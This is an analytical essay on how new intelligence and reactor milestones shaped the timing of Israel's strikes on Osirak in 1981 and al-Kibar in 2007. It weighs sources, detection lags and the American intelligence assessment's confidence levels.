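# New Intelligence as the Trigger for Strikes on Weapons Programmes

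## Strikes prompted by new evidence and strikes prompted by progress

A counterproliferation strike is an attack meant to stop or delay another state's acquisition of a dangerous weapon or capability. Israel has carried out the best-known ones, bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in 2007 and Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Because the attacker strikes before the weapon exists, it has to choose a date, and it usually defends that date by pointing to a change in the programme or in what it has learned about the programme.

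Most of these attacks are preventive, which an article in Military Strategy Magazine describes as choosing to hit a rival while it grows stronger, though its future strength remains uncertain. A pre-emptive strike hits an enemy whose own attack is under way or about to begin, as when Israel attacked Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai desert in 1967. Officials use the two words interchangeably. Two days after the Osirak raid, Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador to Israel, sent Washington a history of the warnings he had passed on. In *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, Lewis (1981) quoted his earlier messages, which warned of a "pre-emptive" strike on the reactor in July 1980 and of "preventive" moves in December, both referring to the same operation.

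The enemy's preparations determine the timing of a pre-emptive strike. A government considering a preventive strike, however, may have months or years in which it could attack, so its choice of when to strike needs a separate explanation from its decision to strike at all.

### The two routes to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction; nearly all the rest is uranium-238.

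Producing plutonium for a bomb requires a reactor. Workers first make uranium into fuel rods (fuel fabrication). While the reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium. Technicians then remove the used fuel and chemically separate the plutonium (reprocessing) in heavily shielded rooms called hot cells. A bomb needs several kilograms. In a 2005 reassessment of the Osirak raid, Dan Reiter put the minimum at 5 kg, for the most sophisticated miniaturized design (*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*).

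A uranium bomb can be made without a reactor, by enriching uranium until its share of uranium-235 is high enough for a weapon. But a reactor sale can also bring a buyer closer to a uranium bomb if the fuel is highly enriched. The fuel that France first agreed to sell Iraq for Osirak contained 93 percent uranium-235, enough for use in a weapon without further enrichment. France then developed a fuel called Caramel, enriched to only 7 percent, which could run the reactor but could not be used in a bomb. Iraq refused it at first, and in 1980 France shipped about 12 kg of the highly enriched fuel. In July 1980 the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, asked President Carter to do everything possible to stop further shipments.

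Both routes end in weaponization, which is the work of designing, testing and assembling a working device from the bomb material. A state that has enough plutonium or uranium for a bomb still needs time to do this work.

### Milestones and discoveries

A milestone is a technical step that the programme takes, such as loading fuel into a reactor or starting to reprocess spent fuel. A discovery is new evidence that changes what an observer believes about the programme, whether or not the programme has changed. The two can come years apart. A secret plant may pass several milestones before a defector or a photograph reveals it to outsiders.

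The detection lag is the time between the start of an activity and an outsider's recognition of it. If a facility takes *T* years to get from first construction to the milestone that matters, and an outsider recognises it after *L* years, the outsider has *T − L* years left to check the evidence, try other measures and, if it chooses, attack. When the lag is long, even a slow programme can seem like a sudden emergency because little time remains once it is recognised.

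Iran provides an example of each kind of change, and neither led to a strike at the time. In late September 2009 President Obama announced that Iran had been building a secret enrichment plant near Fordow. The announcement changed what the public knew without any change in the plant itself. Its date also does not show when American intelligence services first knew about the plant. According to *Restraining an Ally*, a study of the dispute between Israel and the United States in 2011 and 2012, the United States responded by returning to financial pressure and seeking a tougher UN sanctions resolution, which the Security Council passed in June 2010.

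Iran's progress prompted the alarm of 2011. In November of that year Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, began to warn that within about nine months Iran's programme would enter a "zone of immunity", meaning that Iran would have hardened and dispersed its sites beyond the reach of an Israeli attack. Washington could see the same trend, but the United States had heavier bombs and aircraft to carry them, so it would still be able to attack long after Israel could not. The two governments also placed the decisive threshold at different points. Israel's was the stage at which a protected Iran could produce a bomb quickly if it chose to, while Obama's was the actual production of a bomb. Obama's threshold leaves more time for diplomacy but depends more on detection, because a government that waits for Iran to start producing a bomb has to notice before the bomb is complete.

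### Osirak: a date set by the reactor

Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981 is the clearest case of a strike timed by a milestone. Israel did not have to find the reactor, because Iraq's purchase of it was public. France agreed to supply it in 1975, and that September Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* dates Israel's first tentative planning for an attack to 1978. In Reiter's account, Israeli agents blew up the reactor cores in April 1979 while the cores were in France awaiting delivery. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, drawing on declassified files, records that by July 1979 American diplomats were telling their Italian counterparts of a "strong belief" that Iraq sought a nuclear capability.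 In the terms used above, *L* was close to zero and Israel had nearly six years.

Israel was running out of time to strike before Iraq's reactor started up. The Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981), its official explanation to the United Nations, gave two expected start-up dates, the beginning of July and the beginning of September 1981. Israel argued that once the reactor was "hot", bombing it would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad, and that Israel would therefore have had to let Iraq make bombs.

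Lewis's cable offers better evidence than this public justification because it records what Israel did when the reactor was delayed. On 30 September 1980 Iranian aircraft attacked the site. They did little damage, but the French and Italian technicians left for several months. Lewis believed that Israel had been about to strike, called off the raid, and revived the plan only after the technicians returned in early 1981 and the reactor again moved towards operation. He inferred this from the pattern of events and had no Israeli document to prove it. His account fits Begin's remark after the raid that the cabinet had made the decision many months before. It also fits the exchanges between the two countries' experts. In December 1980 Lewis told Begin that they basically agreed on how far Iraq had got, with only small differences over when it could explode a device. The 1980 talks had left Lewis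 certain that Israel would destroy the reactor before it became operational. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* traces how the incoming Reagan administration lost or dismissed his warnings, and the raid took it completely by surprise.

The deadline was less firm than Israel made it sound. French technicians later said that the reactor would not have started until the end of 1981. Warren Donnelly of the Congressional Research Service judged it very unlikely that bombing the running reactor with conventional weapons would have caused lethal exposures in Baghdad. Lewis accepted the argument about a narrow window only on Begin's premise that an Iraqi weapons capability within one to three years was an unacceptable risk. The start-up date affected when Israel would have to strike, but it was not evidence that this premise was right.

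The official explanation ended with a pledge: "Under no circumstances will we allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction" against Israel's people. A week later Begin told an American television audience that the raid would be a precedent for every future Israeli government. This commitment became known as the Begin doctrine. It establishes that Israel will act but not when, so each later case has needed its own explanation of why it was time to act.

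The raid probably also made later programmes harder to detect. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), an assessment by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), called the strike a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. Iraq turned to a secret enrichment programme, according to the Arms Control Association, and Reiter argues that Saddam Hussein committed more money and people after the raid. Any state that drew the same lesson had reason to hide its work, and an attacker cannot choose when to strike a programme it has not discovered.

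### Three kinds of discovery

The evidence behind a strike can show that a programme or facility exists, what it is for, or that a target can be hit now. Each of these claims needs different proof and justifies different things.

The new evidence about Fordow was that the facility existed. Knowing that a facility exists does not establish its purpose. The Osirak reactor was publicly known, for example, but governments disagreed about what it was for. Israel said it had learned from sources "beyond any doubt" that the reactor was designed to produce atomic bombs, while France and Iraq maintained that it was for research. Historians still disagree about how much of a weapons programme Iraq had before the raid.

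Even good evidence of intent leaves open what a facility can do. Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made in a year. The Israelis put it at about 8 kg, the French at 4, the Iraqis at 2 and the CIA at about 1. At 5 kg a bomb, the reactor would have made enough for a first bomb in under eight months of operation by the Israeli estimate and in five years by the CIA's. The Congressional Research Service thought ten to thirty years more likely, even assuming Iraq evaded every inspection. Evasion would have been difficult, since by Reiter's account producing the plutonium for one weapon required moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, in front of resident French technicians whose government controlled the fuel supply. He concludes that Iraq did want a bomb but that this reactor was a poor way to get one. An observer who had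 proved that Iraq wanted a bomb could easily have assumed, wrongly, that the reactor was a good way to get it.

Evidence that a target can be hit now concerns the attacker's opportunity and may have no bearing on the danger. It includes where the air defences are weak, when the site is empty and whether the equipment has arrived. In April 1981 an Iranian raid badly damaged Iraq's air force on the ground, and Israel reportedly saw the damage from reconnaissance aircraft. Israel then struck Osirak on a Sunday, assuming that the 100 to 150 foreign experts there would be away. It announced the next day that this assumption had proved correct and that no foreign expert had been harmed, but the raid had killed a French engineer. Such opportunities close quickly, so the urgency is real, but a government can easily present it as if it came from the weapons programme.

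### How the triggers mix, and how to judge a claim

New evidence and Iraq's progress also both played a part in the strike on Osirak. In 1980 Begin's ministerial committee on security was already discussing an attack. Time's *Attack* reports that the committee met partly because of an intelligence report that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small weapons within a year. Some ministers still objected, mainly because they feared that an attack would damage relations with the United States. The head of Israeli military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, thought that Iraq needed five to ten years to produce the material and wanted to keep looking for a non-military answer. The cabinet approved the raid in October 1980, and the aircraft flew eight months later. The intelligence helped to bring the decision forward, the reactor's schedule limited how long the decision could wait, and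 conditions on the day determined the hour of the attack.

That combination is common. A discovery opens the question, and a milestone known or feared to be near limits the time for answering it. The milestone's date is usually an intelligence estimate too, as Israel's two start-up dates were, and deserves the same scrutiny as the rest. So the claim that new evidence makes a strike necessary now is really several claims, each of which depends on the ones before it:

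1. Establish what is new. This means dating three things separately: when the activity began, when the observer recognised it, and when the observer made it public.
2. Test what the evidence proves. Proof that a site exists may be overwhelming while proof of its purpose, or of the remaining steps to a weapon, is thin.
3. Compare the responses. Fordow led to sanctions, and before bombing Osirak Israel had tried diplomacy, a press campaign and sabotage.
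4. Weigh acting now against waiting for more evidence. The answer turns on which milestone would really close the window, and for whom; in 2011 the same Iranian progress gave Israel and the United States different deadlines.
5. Check whether the evidence set the date at all. Lewis thought that the choice of that particular weekend could well have reflected a wish to warn Syria over the missiles it had placed in Lebanon, and he did not exclude Israel's election, then about three weeks off. If the attack would have come on the same day without the new evidence, then the evidence may still help to justify the strike, but it does not explain the timing.

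## Establishing what is new: the identification of the al-Kibar reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar, a desert site in eastern Syria about 900 yards from the Euphrates. American officials later identified the building as a nearly finished reactor that Syria had built in secret with North Korean help. The decisive new evidence was photographs taken inside the building, which Israel obtained about six months before the raid. How much they added depends on what Israel and the United States already knew.

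The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) gives the fullest account with dates. It is the transcript of a 24 April 2008 session in which intelligence and administration officials explained the case to reporters. The table follows that account.

| Date | What American intelligence had | What it still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| About 1997 | Signs of contact between North Korean nuclear figures and senior Syrian officials | Any grasp, at the time, of what the contacts meant |
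| 2001 | Information showing that the two sides were cooperating; construction at al-Kibar probably began this year | The purpose of the cooperation, and the site |
| 2003 | A judgement that the contacts were probably nuclear, because of who was taking part | The nature and location of any project |
| 2005 | Indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region | The exact place and the type of work |
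| 2005–2006 | Satellite pictures of a large unidentified building near the Euphrates | The building's purpose |
| Spring 2007 | Dozens of photographs taken on the ground, inside and outside the building | The source of the reactor's fuel, and any plant to reprocess it |
| Early August 2007 | Signs that Syria had finished the outside of the pump house and water pipeline | The date on which the reactor would start |

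Analysts assigned the 1997 date in the first row retrospectively. Nobody in Washington knew in 1997 that Syria and North Korea had begun to cooperate on nuclear work. New information in 2001 led analysts to re-examine older reports, which one official described as "collected but not quite understood", and they only then dated the first contacts to about 1997. The official called that date an estimate.

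The officials also said that in 2002 North Korea was buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria and looking for a part for a gas-cooled reactor, but they declined to say when they had learned particular points. American analysts may have known about the part in 2002, which would have given them a strong hint five years before the photographs, or they may have worked it out only in hindsight, in 2007.

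The officials said they had waited seven months to publish the intelligence because public confirmation might have pushed Syria to retaliate, and that they now hoped disclosure would strengthen American negotiators in talks with North Korea. They were making a case as well as giving a chronology, so their account is worth comparing with what Israel has released.

### Why satellites could not identify the building

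The satellite pictures gave analysts a location to watch but little other information. To recognise a reactor from above, analysts look for a heavy electrical supply, large ventilation systems and, above all, cooling. The officials said that none of these was visible at al-Kibar when they first found it. After finishing the main reactor hall, the builders had added thin outer walls and a light false roof, which hid an outline much like that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. The only good earlier pictures in the analysts' archive showed the building after its exterior was complete.

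Syria had hidden much of the reactor's cooling system. Pipes ran from the river up a canyon to an underground tank. The canyon also concealed the reactor building, and an earth mound blocked the view from below.

Syria also left the site without the usual protection, with no visible security and no anti-aircraft missiles nearby, according to Oleson's *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (2019). Code and Dagger's *4 Highlights from Israel's Secret Operation in Syria* (2018), which summarises an investigation by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, reports a former Mossad intelligence chief as saying that the builders wanted the site to pass for a factory. He found that odd because only herdsmen had any reason to be in the area. The location could therefore raise suspicion, but it was not enough to show that the building was a reactor.

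Intercepted messages were unlikely to fill the gap. The Syrian general in charge distrusted electronic communications and sent his orders in sealed envelopes by motorcycle courier, according to a book by the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman cited in Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026).

Until the photographs arrived, the absence of power lines made the building look less like a reactor. Afterwards, it counted against the most innocent explanation, that the reactor was meant to generate electricity, because the reactor could not supply any without a connection to the grid.

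In the months after the raid, outside experts had to judge the site from satellite pictures alone, and they disagreed. NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* records that the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, gave cautious support to the reactor theory in October 2007. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was sceptical. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, recalled on Arms Control Wonk (2018) that he had thought the satellite pictures insufficient. The doubters were wrong, but they had good reason to want more evidence than overhead pictures of a box-shaped building.

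### What the photographs showed

Makovsky (2012) puts the number of photographs at roughly three dozen in *The Silent Strike*, a reconstruction for the New Yorker based on talks with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. The photographs were taken with a hand-held camera at different stages of construction, so they show parts of the building that Syria later covered.

They showed a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor. In this design, graphite slows the neutrons, which lets natural, unenriched uranium sustain a chain reaction. Carbon dioxide carries heat from the core to heat exchangers, where water removes it. Operators insert the fuel and control rods through vertical tubes in the top of the reactor vessel. The control rods regulate the reaction by absorbing neutrons.

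One photograph showed those tubes in a regular pattern across the floor of the reactor hall, before workers had poured concrete around them. Another showed the vessel's steel liner before installation, surrounded by a network of small pipes that would carry water to protect the surrounding concrete from heat and radiation. A third showed the liner in place inside the unfinished concrete vessel. The American officials also considered other uses for the site, but found no turbines or fuel storage for an oil-fired power plant and no pipes for irrigation or water treatment.

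American officials compared the picture of the tubes at al-Kibar with one from Yongbyon and showed that the arrangement was similar. They said only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years. A reporter objected that the design went back to Calder Hall, a British reactor whose plans had long been in circulation, so Syria might have copied it without North Korean engineers. The likeness is therefore better evidence that the building was a reactor than that North Korea helped to build it. American agencies were also less confident about North Korea's part in the construction.

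To connect North Korea and Syria, the officials showed a photograph of Chon Chibu, the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant, beside Ibrahim Othman, who ran Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. Michigan Public (2008) described the two men posing cheerfully on a city street in front of a car with Syrian licence plates. The undated picture proves that they met in Syria, but it proves nothing about al-Kibar. According to Makovsky, the captured photographs also showed North Korean workers at the site, but the Americans did not display those.

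The identification depended on the pictures being genuine and coming from the right building. President Bush, who had the false reports of Iraqi weapons in mind, ordered his intelligence chiefs to verify the Israeli claim. Analysts matched the windows, doors and wall openings in the hand-held pictures to those in satellite images. The interior shots were harder to place, so the analysts worked outwards from a crawlspace near the reactor to a wall, then a window, then a ventilation duct that ran out through the window and was visible from above. Experts at the Department of Energy also judged the photographs valid. A CIA "red team" assigned to challenge the conclusion decided that if the building was not a nuclear reactor, it was a fake one.

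Syria's demolition of the ruins left by the raid, in October 2007, allowed a further check on the photographs. It exposed a concrete reactor vessel and shielded heat-exchanger rooms. According to the U.S. government, their positions matched a computer model that analysts had built from the photographs, a match that forged photographs would have been unlikely to produce.

### How Israel obtained them

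Makovsky writes that Mossad agents entered Othman's home in Vienna in the first days of March 2007, while he was in the city for an IAEA meeting, and copied material from his computer in less than an hour. Other accounts place the burglary in a Vienna hotel room or in London.

The version of the Vienna burglary set in a hotel room is probably the New Yorker's story with one detail changed. Code and Dagger sets the burglary in a hotel but credits the New Yorker, which had described a home. Middle East Eye's *Why Israel struck a Syrian nuclear reactor a decade ago* also sets it in a hotel, and says the break-in had already been reported outside Israel. Neither adds a witness, so the three accounts amount to one source.

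Oleson points out that the German magazine Der Spiegel placed the operation in London, and Al Majalla retells a version from a 2012 book on the Mossad in which agents broke into a Syrian official's London hotel room in July 2007. That date is too late, because the head of the Mossad, Meir Dagan, had already briefed the White House in April, a meeting that Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian reactor* also describes. Other versions put the London burglary in December 2006, which would fit, but they rest on anonymous sources. Israeli agents may also have carried out operations in both cities.

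Participants have confirmed less than the journalists report. Amos Yadlin headed Israeli military intelligence at the time. *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, which he and David Siman-Tov published through the Israeli research institute INSS in 2018, mentions only Mossad operations "in Europe". In August 2026 Yadlin spoke of "an operation with a Syrian scientist", which could describe either a theft or a recruitment. The American officials would say only that they had acquired the photographs.

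Makovsky's account deserves the most weight on the place because he interviewed so many officials, though many of them are unnamed. A better source for the date is an Israeli intelligence report of 30 March 2007, which the army declassified in 2018. The World (2018) quotes its statement that Syria had set up a plutonium-producing reactor "through North Korea". Israel had therefore identified the reactor by 30 March, and according to Makovsky, Dagan showed the findings to the prime minister, Ehud Olmert, on 8 March.

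Calcalist's *Israel Confirms 2007 Attack on Syrian Nuclear Reactor* dates the arrival of the interior pictures to 2006, but also recounts the Vienna story of March 2007. The 2006 date may come from confusion with earlier, weaker evidence.

For someone judging the case for a strike, the date matters far more than the city because it determines how much time was left. The pictures were checked by matching windows and ducts, a test that did not depend on where they came from.

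### What Israel had already collected

Israel's own files go back almost as far as the American ones. In *As Iran talks reach height, IDF reveals 2002 intel doc*, Fabian (2022) describes a military intelligence paper from September 2002 that reported secret projects within Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. The paper raised the suspicion that Syria was starting a weapons programme but said the information did not point to an active one. By 2004 Israel had unverified reports of foreign experts helping Syria, but analysts could not tell whether the experts came from North Korea, Pakistan or a third country. In January 2006 Israel found what it later called its first "substantial evidence" of a reactor.

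According to a Der Spiegel report that Oleson quotes, the US National Security Agency noticed unusually frequent telephone calls in the spring of 2004 between Pyongyang and a place in the Syrian desert called al-Kibar, and sent its file to its Israeli counterpart. If that is right, Israel had the name of the place three years before it knew what was there. The report needs to be treated with caution, however, because it fits poorly with the 2008 briefing, according to which American agencies learned only the region in 2005.

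Analysts had trouble reading the clues partly because they were looking for something else. Iran's programme took priority, and INSS concedes that this drew attention away from Syria. Libya's agreement in late 2003 to give up a secret nuclear programme surprised the Mossad, and Israel began to look for other programmes it had missed. Even then it concentrated on enrichment plants. Code and Dagger reports that one dissenting analyst, "Major Y.", argued that it should also look for plutonium reactors. His hypothesis gave analysts a reason to take an unexplained building near a river seriously.

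In an August 2026 interview with the broadcaster Al Sharq, reported by Al Majalla, Yadlin estimated Israel's knowledge of Syrian nuclear activity and the North Korean link in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100". His memory after twenty years is weak evidence for an exact figure. But his general point is more credible because it reflects poorly on him as an intelligence chief and agrees with Makovsky's account, in which Israel picked up signs of renewed nuclear activity only towards the end of 2006.

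This fits less easily with the army's 2018 statement, reported in WGBH's *Israel acknowledges having bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* (2018), that military intelligence had monitored "the Syrian nuclear project" for two years before the raid. Both can be true if Israel was monitoring suspicious activity that it only later learned was a reactor project. The army's wording obscures that difference by describing the early suspicion in terms that were only justified in 2007.

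Israelis still argue about whether this record amounts to a failure. Harel and Benn report in *No Longer a Secret* that several senior intelligence figures considered it the worst failure since the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Yadlin and Siman-Tov call the reactor a strategic surprise but deny that there was a failure, because Israel found it before it was running. That standard is generous, and Yadlin's own service was at issue. Limor (2022), in *The IDF's laughable attempt to rewrite history on Syria*, attacks the claim that the 2002 paper foresaw the reactor. He argues that the crucial intelligence came almost by accident, from an operation that had gone wrong and that one of the officers involved had expected to yield little.

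A sudden discovery can be mistaken for a sudden change in the programme. Israel's beliefs changed within days in March 2007, when Syria was already in its sixth or seventh year of building. Limor's complaint points to the opposite error of reading the old files as though they had contained the answer all along. The 2002 paper looks prophetic because a reactor was later found, but intelligence services write many such warnings, and the ones that lead nowhere are rarely republished.

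A claim of new evidence should be presented with the earlier intelligence on the same subject. If a government had held the evidence for years, what is new may be its interpretation, or only the decision to publish. At al-Kibar the photographs were new information, and they allowed analysts to identify a building whose purpose had been in question since they first saw it.

### The detection lag

The U.S. government judged that construction probably began in 2001, but gave no month. It also judged that the reactor needed no further visible construction before it could run once Syria had finished the outside of the pipeline and pump house in early August 2007. With that as the milestone, the time to reach it from first construction, *T*, was between about 5.6 and 6.6 years. Israel recognised the reactor in early March 2007, so the detection lag, *L*, was between about 5.2 and 6.2 years.

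*T − L* was about five months. Doubt over the starting date does not affect this, because a later start shortens *T* and *L* by the same amount. Calcalist reports that the North Koreans began turning an existing building into a reactor only in 2004, which would roughly halve the lag but leave *T − L* at about five months. The United States had less time, because Israel did not share the discovery until the second half of April.

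The end of visible construction did not mean that the reactor had started. The American officials thought it could have started at any time from August, although weeks or months of testing were likely first. It contained no fuel when Israel struck. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that the head of the IAEA also called it near-complete in September 2026, after inspectors had visited the site.

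Israeli estimates of the start-up date varied. The report of 30 March 2007 gave an initial worst case of about another year. The army said in 2018 that the reactor had been expected to become active towards the end of 2007, and Yadlin remembered a window of about two months. A worst case should be the earliest plausible date, but according to the later American assessment the reactor could have started about seven months before the report's worst case of spring 2008. The first estimate after a discovery rests on the least information, and this one overstated how much time Israel had.

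One official said that once river water could reach the pumps, in August, every preparation visible from outside was complete. Observers could therefore no longer count on another visible step to warn them before the reactor started running.

### A year earlier or a year later

If Israel had obtained the photographs in March 2006, about seventeen months would have remained instead of five. In 2007, verification and debate in Washington ran from April into July and used up most of the available time. The same process a year earlier would have ended with about a year left, enough for the United States to press for an inspection and see whether Syria gave way, or to search for the fuel and reprocessing plants that the photographs did not show.

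More time would also have had drawbacks. Two governments would have had to keep the secret for longer, and Makovsky reports that Elliott Abrams, a White House official, feared a forewarned Syria could install anti-aircraft weapons or put a kindergarten near the site. Israel's war in Lebanon in the summer of 2006 would have fallen in the middle of the period.

If the reactor had been discovered in March 2008, about seven months after the last visible construction, it might already have been running. Olmert feared that bombing a running reactor would contaminate the Euphrates, but his defence minister, Ehud Barak, argued that a careful attack soon after start-up would not. So even members of the Israeli cabinet disagreed about the deadline for a strike, much as outside experts had disputed the one Israel claimed for Osirak.

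Even with a year's delay, Syria would not have had a bomb by March 2008. According to NTI, the reactor could allegedly have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Seven months at full output would have yielded enough for roughly one weapon at most, all of it still inside highly radioactive used fuel. Israel would then have had to find out where Syria planned to separate the plutonium, and in 2007 neither Israel nor the United States had identified a separation plant.

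## Testing what the evidence proves: the American assessment of 2007

In June 2007, an argument in the White House centred on the missing separation plant. Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, told President Bush he had high confidence that the building at al-Kibar was a reactor but only low confidence that it was part of a nuclear weapons programme. Bush decided not to bomb it. In 2011, participants in the discussions were still arguing about what Hayden had meant by "low".

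A government that receives new evidence must first establish that it is genuine and comes from the right place. It must then infer what the place is for and what its owner intends. American agencies authenticated the al-Kibar evidence very thoroughly, but working out the site's purpose was harder, because photographs of a reactor cannot show what its owner will do with the plutonium.

### Two red teams

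Analysts had matched the windows and ducts in hand-held photographs from an Israeli intelligence operation to satellite images of the building. Hayden (2008), in *Director's Remarks at the Los Angeles World Affairs Council*, said that his analysts also looked for evidence against each possible use of the building. This is a stricter test than looking for support. A supply of river water fits a power station as well as a plutonium reactor, but a power station also needs turbines and power lines, and the building had neither. The reactor was the hardest explanation to refute by this test.

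The agencies then brought in two red teams with opposite orders, according to Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, which is based on interviews with senior Bush administration officials. Neither team had worked on al-Kibar before.

The first was a single private-sector analyst with a top-secret clearance and a reputation for monitoring nuclear programmes. His orders were to show that the building was a reactor. He received the photographs and satellite images without the location, and within a few days he reported that it was a North Korean reactor. This result is weaker than it sounds, because an expert with those orders and pictures of a reactor in front of him was unlikely to conclude anything else. He did identify North Korea as the builder without knowing which country the building was in, but no other state had built this type for decades, so recognising the design was almost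 enough to identify the builder.

The second team was made up of senior analysts from the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence and arms control. Hayden told them to prove that the building was something other than a reactor. They spent about a week considering other explanations, including chemical weapons, missile work and even a secret vanity project of President Assad's. Photographs of the interior ruled out nearly all of these, and the best remaining alternative was the mock-up mentioned earlier, a fake reactor that Assad wanted someone to bomb. Photographs alone could not exclude that, since a good fake would look right. The second team's failure to find a more plausible explanation is better evidence of a reactor than the first team's success, because the second team was trying to reach the opposite answer.

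Secrecy limited this checking, because any additional expert who could have found a mistake might also have leaked the secret. Hayden told Zenko that an agency becomes more certain by "widening the circle", but that this circle had to stay small.

Both teams concentrated on what the building was. Hayden writes, in a passage of his memoir that Zenko quotes, that the second team was also supposed to argue that the reactor was not meant to make plutonium for a weapon, but the alternatives Zenko lists are all about the building's identity. Analysts did test one rival theory of the reactor's purpose, that North Korea had built it as a secret replacement for its own reactor at Yongbyon, which it had promised to shut down. In that case the plutonium would still have gone into bombs, but North Korean ones. Hayden said that analysts worked hard on this idea before setting it aside. The U.S. government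 briefers of April 2008 said that the reactor was "in Syria for Syria" and that North Korea's motive was cash.

### Four judgements and their confidence levels

The journalist Bob Woodward (2011) published Hayden's four judgements in a Washington Post column, which the Bangor Daily News reprinted as *The lesson Cheney didn't learn*. He took them from an unnamed "principal participant". Hayden later repeated the wording in print and disputed only Woodward's interpretation of it, so the labels are reliable. The supporting evidence in the table comes mainly from the 2008 briefing.

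| Judgement | Confidence in summer 2007 | Main support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building is a reactor | High | Interior photographs, matched to satellite images | None that the second red team could find |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for about ten years | High | Many reports of visits, purchases and the people involved | The starting date was an estimate |
| North Korea built this reactor | Medium | The likeness to Yongbyon; a North Korean cargo, probably for the site, in 2006 | Less evidence than for the wider cooperation |
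| The reactor is part of a weapons programme | Low | No other sensible use for the reactor; the cost and secrecy of the project | No reprocessing plant, fuel plant or warhead work |

In Woodward's version of the second judgement, the two countries had cooperated for ten years "on a nuclear reactor program". The briefers were more careful, expressing high confidence in nuclear cooperation generally but only medium confidence, at the time of the raid, that North Korea had helped with this particular reactor. Their confidence in that help rose because of North Korean activity that American agencies detected after the strike. Their confidence that there was a weapons programme did not change.

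A confidence level describes the evidence behind a judgement. The American estimate on Iran released in December 2007 explained that high confidence generally meant good information. Low confidence meant that the information was questionable, too fragmentary for solid inferences, or from sources that worried the analysts. The estimate added that a high-confidence judgement could still be wrong.

The history of that Iran estimate shows how a level can move on its own. In the column in which he answered Woodward, *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (2011), which the Bangor Daily News also carried, Hayden recalled that in mid-2007 his analysts were about to repeat their judgement that Iran was determined to get a bomb. They planned to lower their confidence from high to medium. They had learned nothing to suggest that Iran had changed its mind, but their supporting information was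 getting old. (New information then arrived that Iran had stopped its weaponization work, and the estimate changed for that reason.)

So an analyst can think something is very likely and still report low confidence in it, which the briefers said was their position on Syria. They had presented all four points to Bush as conclusions, including the one about weapons, and used the confidence levels to show him how much of each conclusion came from evidence and how much from reasoning. On weapons, they reasoned that a government would not spend so much and run such a risk for a reactor that could not generate electricity and was poorly suited to research, unless it wanted the plutonium for bombs. But the agencies had no direct evidence of the other parts of a weapons programme.

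A reporter at the briefing pointed out that Yongbyon has a reprocessing plant beside its reactor and al-Kibar had none, and one of the officials conceded that the project "makes no sense without that". The official presumably thought that a plant existed or would exist somewhere, but the remark could also support the opposite conclusion, that the lack of a plant weakened the weapons explanation. The officials would say only that there was no reprocessing plant "in the region of al Kibar", which left open the possibility of one elsewhere in Syria. They said nothing when asked where the uranium would come from.

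Public accounts of the assessment quickly dropped its confidence levels. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued on the day of the briefing, said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, but gave no confidence level for the claim. Four days later Hayden told reporters that the reactor would have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons within a year of reaching full operation. JTA, a Jewish news agency, opened its report by saying the reactor had been "nearly ready to produce two bombs", which left out the year of operation, the missing separation plant and all the weaponization work.

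### The quarrel over "low confidence"

The quarrel began with the memoirs of Dick Cheney, Bush's vice president, who had argued for an American strike but persuaded no one else in the room. Woodward objected that Cheney had left out the low-confidence judgement. He called it Hayden's "anti-slam dunk", after the phrase associated with the mistaken case against Iraq. According to Woodward, Hayden stressed the last of his four points and later told others that he had shaped the presentation to discourage an attack, because the intelligence was weak.

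Hayden denied it in a Washington Post column. He wrote that he had told the president that al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme, that he could conceive of no other use for it, and that the label was low only because the other essentials were missing. He said that intelligence does not shape briefings to produce a decision. The same day, the Washington Examiner's *Correcting the Rewritten Record* replied that the column "does not add up".

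After the raid, the CIA officers who had worked on al-Kibar issued a coin with a map of Syria and the words "No core, no war". Woodward presented it as a sign that they were satisfied at not having overreached as they had in Iraq. Hayden said the phrase had been the slogan of the whole effort and meant that the reactor must never run ("no core") and that stopping it must not set off a regional conflict ("no war"). On his reading, the slogan was compatible with bombing the reactor.

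Hayden's reading of the coin is the better one. He gave it in a talk at Georgetown University. The nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis cited the talk in *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). Hayden's reading also fits his later interview with Ynet, in which he described an April 2007 conversation at CIA headquarters about how to destroy the reactor without starting an all-out war. The coin is therefore poor evidence that the CIA thought the case against Syria was weak.

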